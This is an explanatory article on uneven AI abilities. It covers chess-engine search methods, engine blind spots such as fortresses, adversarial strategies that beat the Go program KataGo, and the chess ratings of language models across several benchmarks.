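# Machine achievements in chess and art, persistent elementary errors, and what they show about AI progress

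## What does it mean to call AI capabilities uneven?

Artificial intelligence systems match or beat human experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers use the word "jagged" for such a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which differs sharply from the human one. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a widely repeated example. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a set of 720 questions about 180 analog clock designs, told the time correctly in only 50.6% of cases, compared with 90.1% for people.

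People who accept both results still disagree about whether a weakness like this makes a system less dangerous, or whether its strengths can do harm regardless of what it fails at. They also disagree about whether the failure shows that the system never understood even the things it seems to do well, or only that machines acquire abilities in a different order from people.

### Three kinds of system

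The label "AI" covers programs that have little in common. A chess engine only chooses chess moves and cannot write a sentence. Stockfish, the best-known engine, evaluates millions of positions per second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome it can find. Other engines rely more on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. In both designs, the code works out which moves are legal and chooses among them.

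A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes the procedure. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The training program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Further training, much of it based on human workers' judgments of the answers, turns the network into a chatbot. Developers also train some language models, called reasoning models, to write out long step-by-step working before they answer.

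A model that predicts text can play a game if the moves are written as text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, demonstrated this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. He wrote each solution as a sentence using 17 symbols: the fifteen tiles, a blank and a full stop. The first sixteen symbols in the sentence give the starting board, each later symbol is the tile that slides into the gap, and the full stop marks the end. After the starting board, a model that predicts the next symbol is therefore choosing the next move. Chess moves can also be written as text, but a model that only predicts text can make illegal moves, which a chess engine's code prevents.

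An image generator produces a picture from a written description. Developers train it on pictures with captions. Many generators start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture that fits the description is left. Chat products often put a language model and an image generator behind the same text box, so a user can easily blame one for the other's mistake.

### One system or several

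"AI plays superhuman chess" and "AI makes silly mistakes" can both be true without any single system being uneven, because the first claim is usually about a chess engine such as Stockfish and the second about a chatbot. It is not surprising that two different systems have different strengths.

The clock example has this flaw. Gemini Deep Think won the medal, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High scored the 50.6%. Deep Think is not among the fifteen models in Stanford HAI's chart of clock scores. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, nevertheless attributed the clock errors to the "same top-tier model" that had won the medal.

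Stanford HAI's figures show the same contrast within single models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about diagrams, tables and charts, which put it within half a percentage point of the best human expert. The same model read only 32.2% of the clocks correctly. Both tests use images, so a general inability to process images cannot explain the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating in the Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It came last of the fifteen models on clocks, with 8.9%.

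Those scores date from February and March 2026, and all three companies have released stronger models since. There is a newer example from chess, but interpreting it requires attention to how the test works.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and ratings

ClockBench and MMMU are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmark scores can overstate a system's ability for several reasons, as Mitchell explains in The Yale Review. The training data may contain the questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system may also reach the right answer for a bad reason. One network sorted photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly because malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them.

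Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model sees, which tools it has and what happens when it errs. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a public ranking of language models at chess, and its operators publish the details of their harness. At each turn, the harness gives the model the position in two written forms, the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any reasoning the model wrote earlier. The model must reply with a single move. If the move is illegal, the software reports this and allows one retry; a second illegal move loses the game. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes a different design that adds memory and enforces legal moves. The post attributes the models' bad chess mostly to bad prompting. That may be partly right, but enforcing legal moves also hides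 from spectators how often the model proposes illegal ones.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, allows a more recent comparison of abilities within one system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that extends to research problems. In mid-November, ChessBenchLLM rated the same model, at its high reasoning setting, at 1996, roughly the level of a decent club player. About 0.5% of its first attempts at a move were illegal. If these errors are independent, a forty-move game has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. A program in the same ranking that picks its moves at random is rated 400 and has never made an illegal move.

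The comparison is loose. The mathematics score comes from the company itself, and the two tests used different harnesses. Even "the same model" needs qualification, because Astra's chess rating drops to 1864 at the medium setting.

Numbers like 1996 belong to a family of rating systems that descends from the work of the physicist Arpad Elo. An Elo rating has meaning only through the result it predicts. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then for A:

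expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Astra is rated 1996. Maia-1900, a neural-network engine that imitates human players of a given level, has a fixed rating of 1816 on the same list. The exponent for Astra's expected score against Maia-1900 is (1816 − 1996)/400 = −0.45, and 10 to that power is about 0.355. Astra's expected score is therefore 1/1.355, or about 0.74 per game, which is about 74 points from a hundred games.

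ChessBenchLLM uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. After 61 games, its 95% interval for Astra ran from 1895 to 2096. Putting those two values in the formula gives a range of 0.61 to 0.83 for the expected score against Maia-1900. Many models on the list have played far fewer games.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. The Arena also reports ratings on an Elo-like scale, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503. That score doesn't measure how well it plays chess, but it can be compared with the 1,454 of GLM-5, then the best model whose weights anyone could download. By the same formula, a 49-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes.

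### Chess, Moravec's paradox and the AI effect

Researchers once treated chess as a test of intelligence. This was reasonable, because the game has exact rules and a clear result, and people need years of study and a good deal of planning ahead to play it well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that early AI research had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and proving theorems. Telling a coffee cup from a chair did not count, because any small child can do it. Many researchers assumed that once machines had mastered the hard problems, vision and common sense would soon follow.

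In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern now called Moravec's paradox. He observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing, balancing and grasping for a very long time, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand years. People use the older skills so smoothly that they do not notice them and assume they are easy. Abstract reasoning feels hard because humans are new to it and not very good at it. Engineers trying to copy human abilities should therefore expect the most trouble with the effortless ones, and may find that the ones people struggle with are simple.

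Moravec's paradox still fits robots fairly well. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, against 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated manipulation. The paradox fits clock reading less well, because evolution did not prepare people to read a dial. Children learn it at school, much as they learn arithmetic, so one might have expected machines to find it easy. A defender of Moravec can answer that locating two thin hands is an old visual skill, though Gemini's score on college-level diagrams weakens that answer. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. On that reading, tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, are left out of the discussion, so the remaining tasks are bound to look paradoxical.

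When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that it had won by brute force and understood nothing. The historian Pamela McCorduck saw this as part of a recurring pattern in the field, in which people stop treating the ability to solve a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. This pattern is called the "AI effect", popularly summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

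Observers had valued chess as a test because they supposed that only a general thinker could play it well. Deep Blue refuted that supposition, so they were right to think less of the test. For chess, at least, this seems more like admitting a mistake than moving the goalposts or reacting out of wounded pride. That defense weakens if critics downgrade every test a machine passes without ever naming in advance an achievement that would count.

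### Where the word "jagged" came from

The current vocabulary began with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of management consultants working with GPT-4. The paper proposed the phrase "jagged technological frontier", which the later journal version defines through perceived difficulty. Of two tasks that look equally hard to a professional, AI assistance improves the work on one and damages it on the other. The definition concerns people working with an AI system, not the system alone.

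Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied "jagged" to the systems themselves in 2024, when he coined "jagged intelligence". He wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards, others "fail catastrophically", and "it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, 2026). Ethan Mollick often gets credit for "jagged frontier", as in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), although he wrote the 2023 paper with eight co-authors.

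In April 2025, Mollick suggested that the best models of the day were a "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be trusted. He granted that a calculator is also superhuman at some things and useless at others, but said the models differed because they could handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody had trained them on.

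By 2026 the word "jagged" had reached writing for governments. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists the medal and clock results among its headline findings as an example of the "jagged frontier", a phrase first used about consultants and their tools. Its chapter on technical performance, whose intended readers include policymakers, describes the same results as "jagged intelligence", and so uses a term for the nature of the machine interchangeably with the earlier phrase.

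What people mean by uneven is still changing. In November 2026, after early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, and chess offers a small counterexample. On ChessBenchLLM, Fable 5.2 at its high setting proposed an illegal move on 1.8% of first attempts, though the sample was only eleven games.

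### Uneven compared with whom?

Karpathy's phrase "by human standards" applies to the successes as much as to the failures, and every later use of the term makes the same comparison with people. One Stanford HAI chart sets the human baseline on each benchmark at 100%, so a system at 105% does 5% better than people. A different standard would show unevenness in different places. Compared with a calculator, for example, a person who can write a novel but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers would have very uneven abilities.

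Human abilities are a useful standard because they tend to go together. Karpathy, in the post that Metz quotes, contrasted the models with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell likewise observes in The Yale Review that one human skill often predicts similar ones. Exams depend on this correlation. A bar exam tests a small part of what lawyers do, but it is informative because people who pass can usually do much of the rest. A language model trained on a large part of the internet may pass without being able to do the rest, so the same score supports a weaker conclusion. Similarly, if an educated adult could not read a clock, one would suspect a serious problem that reached well beyond clocks, but suspecting the same of a language model would require separate evidence.

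Even though human abilities are correlated, one person can be much better at some things than others. Some fine mathematicians cannot draw, some strong chess players get lost in their own town, and people misread about one clock in ten on ClockBench. Since everyone has strong and weak subjects, a model is jagged only if the gaps between its abilities are wider than those among one person's talents, or occur where people rarely have gaps.

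## How do chess engines beat every human, and where do they still fail?

A chess position usually has 30 to 40 legal moves, and each allows about as many replies, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Engines instead look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning. A search algorithm determines which lines to follow and where to stop, and an evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line. Nearly all strong engines belong to one of two families, which build these components differently.

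### Tree search with pruning

A small example shows the method that IBM's Deep Blue and today's Stockfish share. Suppose White can choose between moves A, B and C, Black has two replies to each, and the engine looks no further ahead. An evaluation function scores each of the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favoring White.

| White's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Worth to White |
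|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −2 | not examined | −2 at most |
| C | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Black will pick whichever reply gives the lower score, so A is worth +1, not +3. The engine then looks at B and finds a reply that scores −2. It can skip Black's other reply, because B is now worth −2 at most and White already has a move worth +1. Even if the other reply lost Black's queen and scored +9, Black would not choose it. C is worth +2, so the engine plays C. Programmers call skipping replies in this way alpha-beta pruning, and it always gives a move as good as a full search to the same depth would.

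The amount of work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the engine examines moves. If the engine had started with C and then examined Black's better reply to A and B first, it would have evaluated four positions instead of five. With an unlucky order, it would have evaluated all six. A full search d moves deep with b options at each step needs b^d evaluations, whereas alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs about 2b^(d/2). For 35 options and six moves (three by each side), that is about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. But perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so engines must guess, for instance by trying captures first. In the late 1950s, researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967, and underestimated how hard move ordering would be.

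Deep Blue used special chips to search about 200 million positions per second, with an evaluation function written by hand. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) identifies Stockfish's method as principal variation search, a refinement of alpha-beta. The engine examines the most promising move thoroughly, checks quickly whether any other move could be better, and searches further only those that might be. Stockfish also cuts short lines that look unpromising, which, unlike alpha-beta pruning, occasionally discards the right move.

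Modern versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of handwritten rules. Because a chess move changes only a few squares, the program can update most of the network's first calculations instead of repeating them, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Engines had already become much more efficient before this change. In 2009, a program on a mobile phone scored nine wins and a draw in a tournament in Buenos Aires while searching fewer than 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, but the program clearly made up for much of its lower speed by choosing better which positions to search.

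### Self-play and guided search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win) for the expected result. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out how the search uses them. The program builds its tree one position at a time. On each pass, or simulation, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

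Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value from earlier simulations of the move, and P is the network's probability for it. N counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and n counts those that then played this move. C is a slowly growing number that controls how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the value to the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

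In a position with 100 simulations so far and C set to 1, suppose one move has an average of 0.30, a probability of 0.6 and 89 tries, for a total of 0.30 + 6/90, or about 0.37. Another has an average of 0.20, a probability of 0.3 and 9 tries, for a total of 0.20 + 3/10 = 0.50. The next simulation therefore goes to the second move, which looks weaker but has been tried less often. The network gave a third move a probability of 0.001, and no simulation has tried it, so its total is 0.01. If that is the winning move, the search may take a very long time to find it.

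AlphaZero trains its network by playing games against itself, with some randomness in the first 30 moves to add variety. The training program then adjusts the network to bring its value output closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to how often the search tried each move. Because the search finds better moves than the network's first guess, imitating the search improves the network, and the improved network guides a better search. Without search, the network is about 1,000 Elo points weaker than the full program, according to Zahavy and colleagues. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 300 games against the full program.

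Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses the same method as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's success also encouraged the developers of Stockfish and most other engines to adopt neural networks, which has made the two families of engines more alike.

### The matches and the ratings

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, but his loss in the opening game was the first by a reigning champion to a computer at normal tournament speed. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

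A one-point margin over six games did not prove much, and the next matches were close. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a commercial program. He won two of the games with anti-computer tactics, playing quietly for long-term advantages that lay further ahead than the program could search. Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003. But in 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5½–½. Late in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a desktop computer, beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, 4–2. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in one game, so the score may exaggerate the difference. Nobody has staged a major match on equal terms since.

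The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The engine Komodo was rated 3361 on a Swedish computer list in 2016, and Stockfish has since been rated above 3600 on engine lists. These ratings aren't directly comparable with Carlsen's, because the international chess federation, FIDE, rates games between people, while the engine lists rate games between engines. The Elo formula's prediction that Komodo would score 94% against Carlsen therefore means little. Match results leave no real doubt that engines are better, but only a long series of games between engines and people could establish by how many points.

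### Fortresses and Penrose positions

Engines still misjudge some positions that people find fairly easy. Many of these are fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defensive setup that the stronger side can never break down. In one position by the physicist Roger Penrose, each side has a king and five pawns, and Black also has a knight and three bishops. A person can see that the pawns block one another, that neither side can ever make progress, and that White can draw by moving the king back and forth. An engine that searches twenty moves ahead still finds Black far ahead in material at the end of every line. The rules declare a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but the search usually can't reach that far.

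Zahavy and colleagues assembled 53 such positions, including many variations on two by Penrose, and tested whether engines could classify each as a win, draw or loss. Stockfish 15, released in 2022, classified 56.6% correctly with twenty minutes per position. AlphaZero classified 45.3% correctly with 100 million simulations per position. On a standard set of about a thousand strategic puzzles, the same programs scored 99.5% and 97.0%. Chess players had composed or collected the hard positions specifically to defeat computers, so these failure rates do not show how often engines go wrong in ordinary games.

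The same paper contains good evidence about the cause. When the researchers let AlphaZero start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the answers, it learned to judge 96% of the Penrose set correctly. So the design doesn't prevent a program like this from evaluating a fortress. After training on a random two-thirds of the set, AlphaZero judged 88% of the remaining positions correctly. But when the researchers held back Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations from training, it judged only 12% of those correctly. The program had learned to handle fortresses that resembled ones it had practiced, rather than the general idea of a fortress.

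Zahavy and colleagues also tried to reduce such gaps by combining players with different habits. They trained ten players within one network and rewarded nine of them for reaching positions unlike those the others reached. A rule based on search statistics then chose which player's answer to use. On 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had found hard for engines, ordinary AlphaZero solved 66.0% and the team solved 77.6%. The gain on the Penrose set was much smaller, from 45.3% to 49.7%, and one player alone scored slightly higher than the team. The team would have scored 54.7% on that set if the rule had chosen a correct answer whenever any player had one, so some correct answers went unused.

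The team was 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring 57% in games between them. The games allowed about a tenth of a second per move and started from 74 openings chosen to favor one side. For each opening, the researchers used the team member that had done best in other games from that opening against the same opponent, so the advantage would probably be smaller against an unfamiliar one.

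### Contradictory evaluations

Puzzles with known answers can only reveal mistakes that people already understand. To find a superhuman engine's errors when nobody knows the right answer, Fluri and colleagues compared evaluations that logically have to agree. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating the position cannot change this either. If an engine gives very different numbers for the two positions, at least one of them must be wrong.

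The team ran such checks on Leela Chess Zero, using 400 evaluations per search. The engine evaluates positions from −1 to 1, as AlphaZero does. Across 400,000 positions with a forced move, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% and by more than 0.5 in 0.01%, or about 40 positions. A change of 0.5 is a serious contradiction, equal to a quarter of a point in the expected score. Rotations and reflections produced changes that large in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. This rate is higher partly because the test was harsher, using artificial positions with randomly placed pieces and taking the largest disagreement among seven transformed boards.

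Rare errors can still decide games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move allowed White to force checkmate, and after it Leela's estimate for Black dropped to 0%.

Giving the engine more time reduces the contradictions, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a search a thousand times larger would reduce them by a factor of roughly 40 to 500, and some would still remain. A program that searched for contradictions by repeatedly altering positions to make the disagreement worse found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed each type of check on some positions, though its numbers are not directly comparable with Leela's.

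### Trained opponents in Go

None of this shows that an opponent could reliably steer a superhuman program into its mistakes. The clearest demonstration of that comes from Go, where players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's internal settings.

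The first adversary won by getting KataGo, when playing without search, to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-coded rule and trained a new adversary, which exploited a more serious weakness. It builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Its estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

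KataGo is much stronger than any person when it runs 4,096 simulations per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary is otherwise a weak Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

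People can copy the adversary's strategy. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as simple enough for an amateur, though the player in the paper's demonstration was a co-author described there as a Go expert. After studying the adversary's games, he won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs.

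KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon became almost immune to the original adversary, but after the adversary trained further against the improved network, its win rate rose back to 47% at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of this defense, along with two other defenses. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

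| Program | Defense | Simulations per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | practice from ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | practice from a wider set of positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

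The figure for December 2023 comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. A different adversary achieved the 56%, so the rise does not mean that KataGo got worse, and the defenses cannot be ranked precisely from the table. None of them stopped the attack, and every adversary in the table won with some variant of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which gave away two stones for no good reason and lost 91% of games at 512 simulations.

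The transformer result rules out the older networks' reliance on local patches as the cause of the fault. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practices only against itself may never face an opponent that builds these rings, so it never loses by misjudging them. This is consistent with the Penrose results, where practice fixed the familiar cases and few others.

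The defenses helped somewhat. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, reports that after the nine rounds of training, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. In the alternating scheme, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way of generating attacks might make a robust program possible. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how well current versions of KataGo would hold up.

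### What "superhuman" means for a game program

The Go results do not fit on the Elo rating scale, where a player who beats strong opponents is expected to beat weak ones too. An adversary that scores 97.3% against KataGo should have a rating about 620 points higher. But amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats the best professionals.

Handicap games show that KataGo's strength depends heavily on the kind of position. In 2026 the leading Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1 with a head start of two stones, apparently without using the ring pattern or any similar trick. So one of the best human players needs about two stones to compete in normal play, while a much weaker player who knows the ring pattern can give the program nine stones and win.

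These programs are therefore superhuman in the positions that normally arise, and chess engines are so by a very large margin, but they are not superhuman in every position the rules allow. For most chess players the difference hardly matters, since they have no practical way to steer Stockfish into a position it misjudges. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In chess, anti-computer tactics now rarely succeed. One of the last well-known successes was in 2008, when the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the top engine, and won after the engine pressed too hard for a win. But a rating based on ordinary games cannot rule out a weakness that ordinary opponents never look for. KataGo had been public for about three years, and professionals were using it for practice, before anyone reported the ring attack.

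## Why do general language models play worse chess than engines?

To choose a chess move, a player must know where the pieces are, work out which moves the rules allow, and compare where those moves lead. An engine's code tracks the pieces and finds the legal moves, and its search compares where they lead. A language model has to do all three by generating text, with no separate program to track the board or look ahead. If it works through a long line of play, it usually does so in its written reasoning.

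Until 2025, most language models played chess too poorly to finish a game. The best ones now play roughly like good club players, still far below engines. Much of the published research covers models that newer ones have since replaced, so its findings may not apply to current models.

### Games against random moves

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested more than 50 models against about the weakest opponent possible, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On each turn, it could request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it had no record of earlier moves. A model lost if it gave three invalid replies in one exchange or used ten exchanges without moving. The game was a draw after 100 moves by each side.

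The 15 reasoning models in the main comparison won 45.4% of their games against the random player on average, and the 29 non-reasoning models won 0.7%. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 of its games. The random player rarely won by checkmate, but 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games ended because the model broke the format or kept trying illegal moves. Some models followed the instructions and still could not win. GPT-4o, for example, drew 27 of its 30 games, most of which ran to the move limit or close to it.

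The researchers then matched a few of the better models against Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125. They gave each model the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the total score it achieved. The strongest, o3 at its low setting, was rated 758, slightly above the average Chess.com player.

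In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ran over 800 games with 13 models and gave most of them a list of the legal moves. No model beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human players of about average strength on Lichess. o3 came closest, rated 272 points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of 17% against Maia-1100. Even with the list, a few models ranked below a player that chose moves at random, mostly because they did not answer in the required format. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, when most of the models were more than a year old.

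### Kaggle's tournaments

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, a series of contests between AI models, with a chess knockout for eight language models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, warned that such models played games "not very well atm", in a post reproduced in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). OpenAI's o3 won all twelve of its games, four each against Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

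Twelve games against other language models cannot show how good o3 is by human standards, so Kaggle also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models, using text alone and no tools. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) lists the resulting estimated human ratings as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. An engine needs a rating of about 3000 to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main computer event.

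The Spectator's *LLM chess* observed that nearly all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, an opening that has been written about extensively. The openings often made sense, and the serious errors came later. This pattern would be expected if the models had memorized openings but had no memorized moves to follow afterwards, though human amateurs who study openings show a milder version of it.

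By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess list, and Google scheduled an exhibition match between them. Google described the gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation as significant. Google owns Kaggle and made both models, but an outside ranking, ChessBenchLLM (described in the first section), also shows the gain. It rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 345 and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high setting, at 1963. ChessBenchLLM's game log shows that on one day in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost three games to the random player, after 7, 12 and 19 moves, and made two illegal moves in each.

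### The ranking in November 2026

On November 15, 2026, the top language model on ChessBenchLLM was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, rated 2243, more than 400 points above Maia-1900. That rating was based on only 13 games (seven wins, five losses and one draw), and its 95% interval was 2038 to 2449. Even a rating of 2038 implies an expected score of 78% against Maia-1900, so Carbon is very probably the stronger player under these conditions. At its high setting, Carbon had played one game and lost it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2037 at the medium setting is better established because it is based on 60 games.

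The ratings at the top may still be too high. The operators added Eubos, a search-based engine with a fixed rating of 2357, to measure the strongest models. Eubos has won 63 games, drawn one and lost none. A model with a true rating of 2000 should score about 11% against it, or seven points in 64 games, but Eubos's opponents have scored only half a point in total. That would be expected if most of them were much weaker models, but the list doesn't break down the results by opponent. ChessBenchLLM's operator also predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. The Go results in the previous section make that plausible.

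Newer language models are not always better at chess. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, has a rating of 1643 from 118 games, while GPT-5.6 Sol (high), from July 2026, has a rating of 1587. Their intervals overlap, but after nearly three years of development the newer model should be clearly ahead. GPT-5.5 (high), from April 2026, has a rating of 378 from 38 games, with an interval of 258 to 498 that includes the random player's rating of 400.

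### One model, four ratings

The four tests give o3 very different ratings.

| Test | What the model gets | What fixes the rating scale | o3's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | board and legal moves on request, no history | Dragon's Chess.com levels | 758 (low setting) |
| ChessBenchLLM | board in two written forms, all earlier moves, its own earlier reasoning | Maia engines, Eubos, random player at 400 | 1334 |
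| Kaggle, from Chessdom | text only, no tools | estimated human ratings | 1686 |
| Liu and colleagues | board and the last ten moves | no outside anchor, players start at 1500 | 1948 |

Much of the spread in ratings comes from differences between the scales. Maia-1100 is rated 2220 in ChessArena and 1628 on ChessBenchLLM, while the random player is rated 1524 and 400 respectively. Subtracting a constant would not reconcile the scales, because the two programs are 696 points apart in ChessArena and 1,228 apart on ChessBenchLLM.

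Different scales cannot explain every disagreement, though. On ChessBench, a separate benchmark from ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 1149 and GPT-5.5 has 1119. With a 30-point rating gap, GPT-5.5 would be expected to score about 46% of the points in a match between them. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini has 2178 at its high setting and GPT-5.5 has 501 at its extra-high setting. With that gap of 1,677, GPT-5.5 would be expected to score about one point in 15,600 games. Changing a scale's zero point shifts both ratings equally, so it cannot explain why the gaps differ. The ChessBench ratings need some caution because they come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the benchmark's results that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote in July 2026.

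Illegal moves are an obvious possible reason. The summary gives a "coherence" score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, a legal-move rate of p gives a coherence of p × p^40, so p must be about 99.5%. ChessBenchLLM reports similar rates for the model, 99.5% at its medium setting and 99.7% at high, so Gemini seems to make illegal moves about equally often in both tests.

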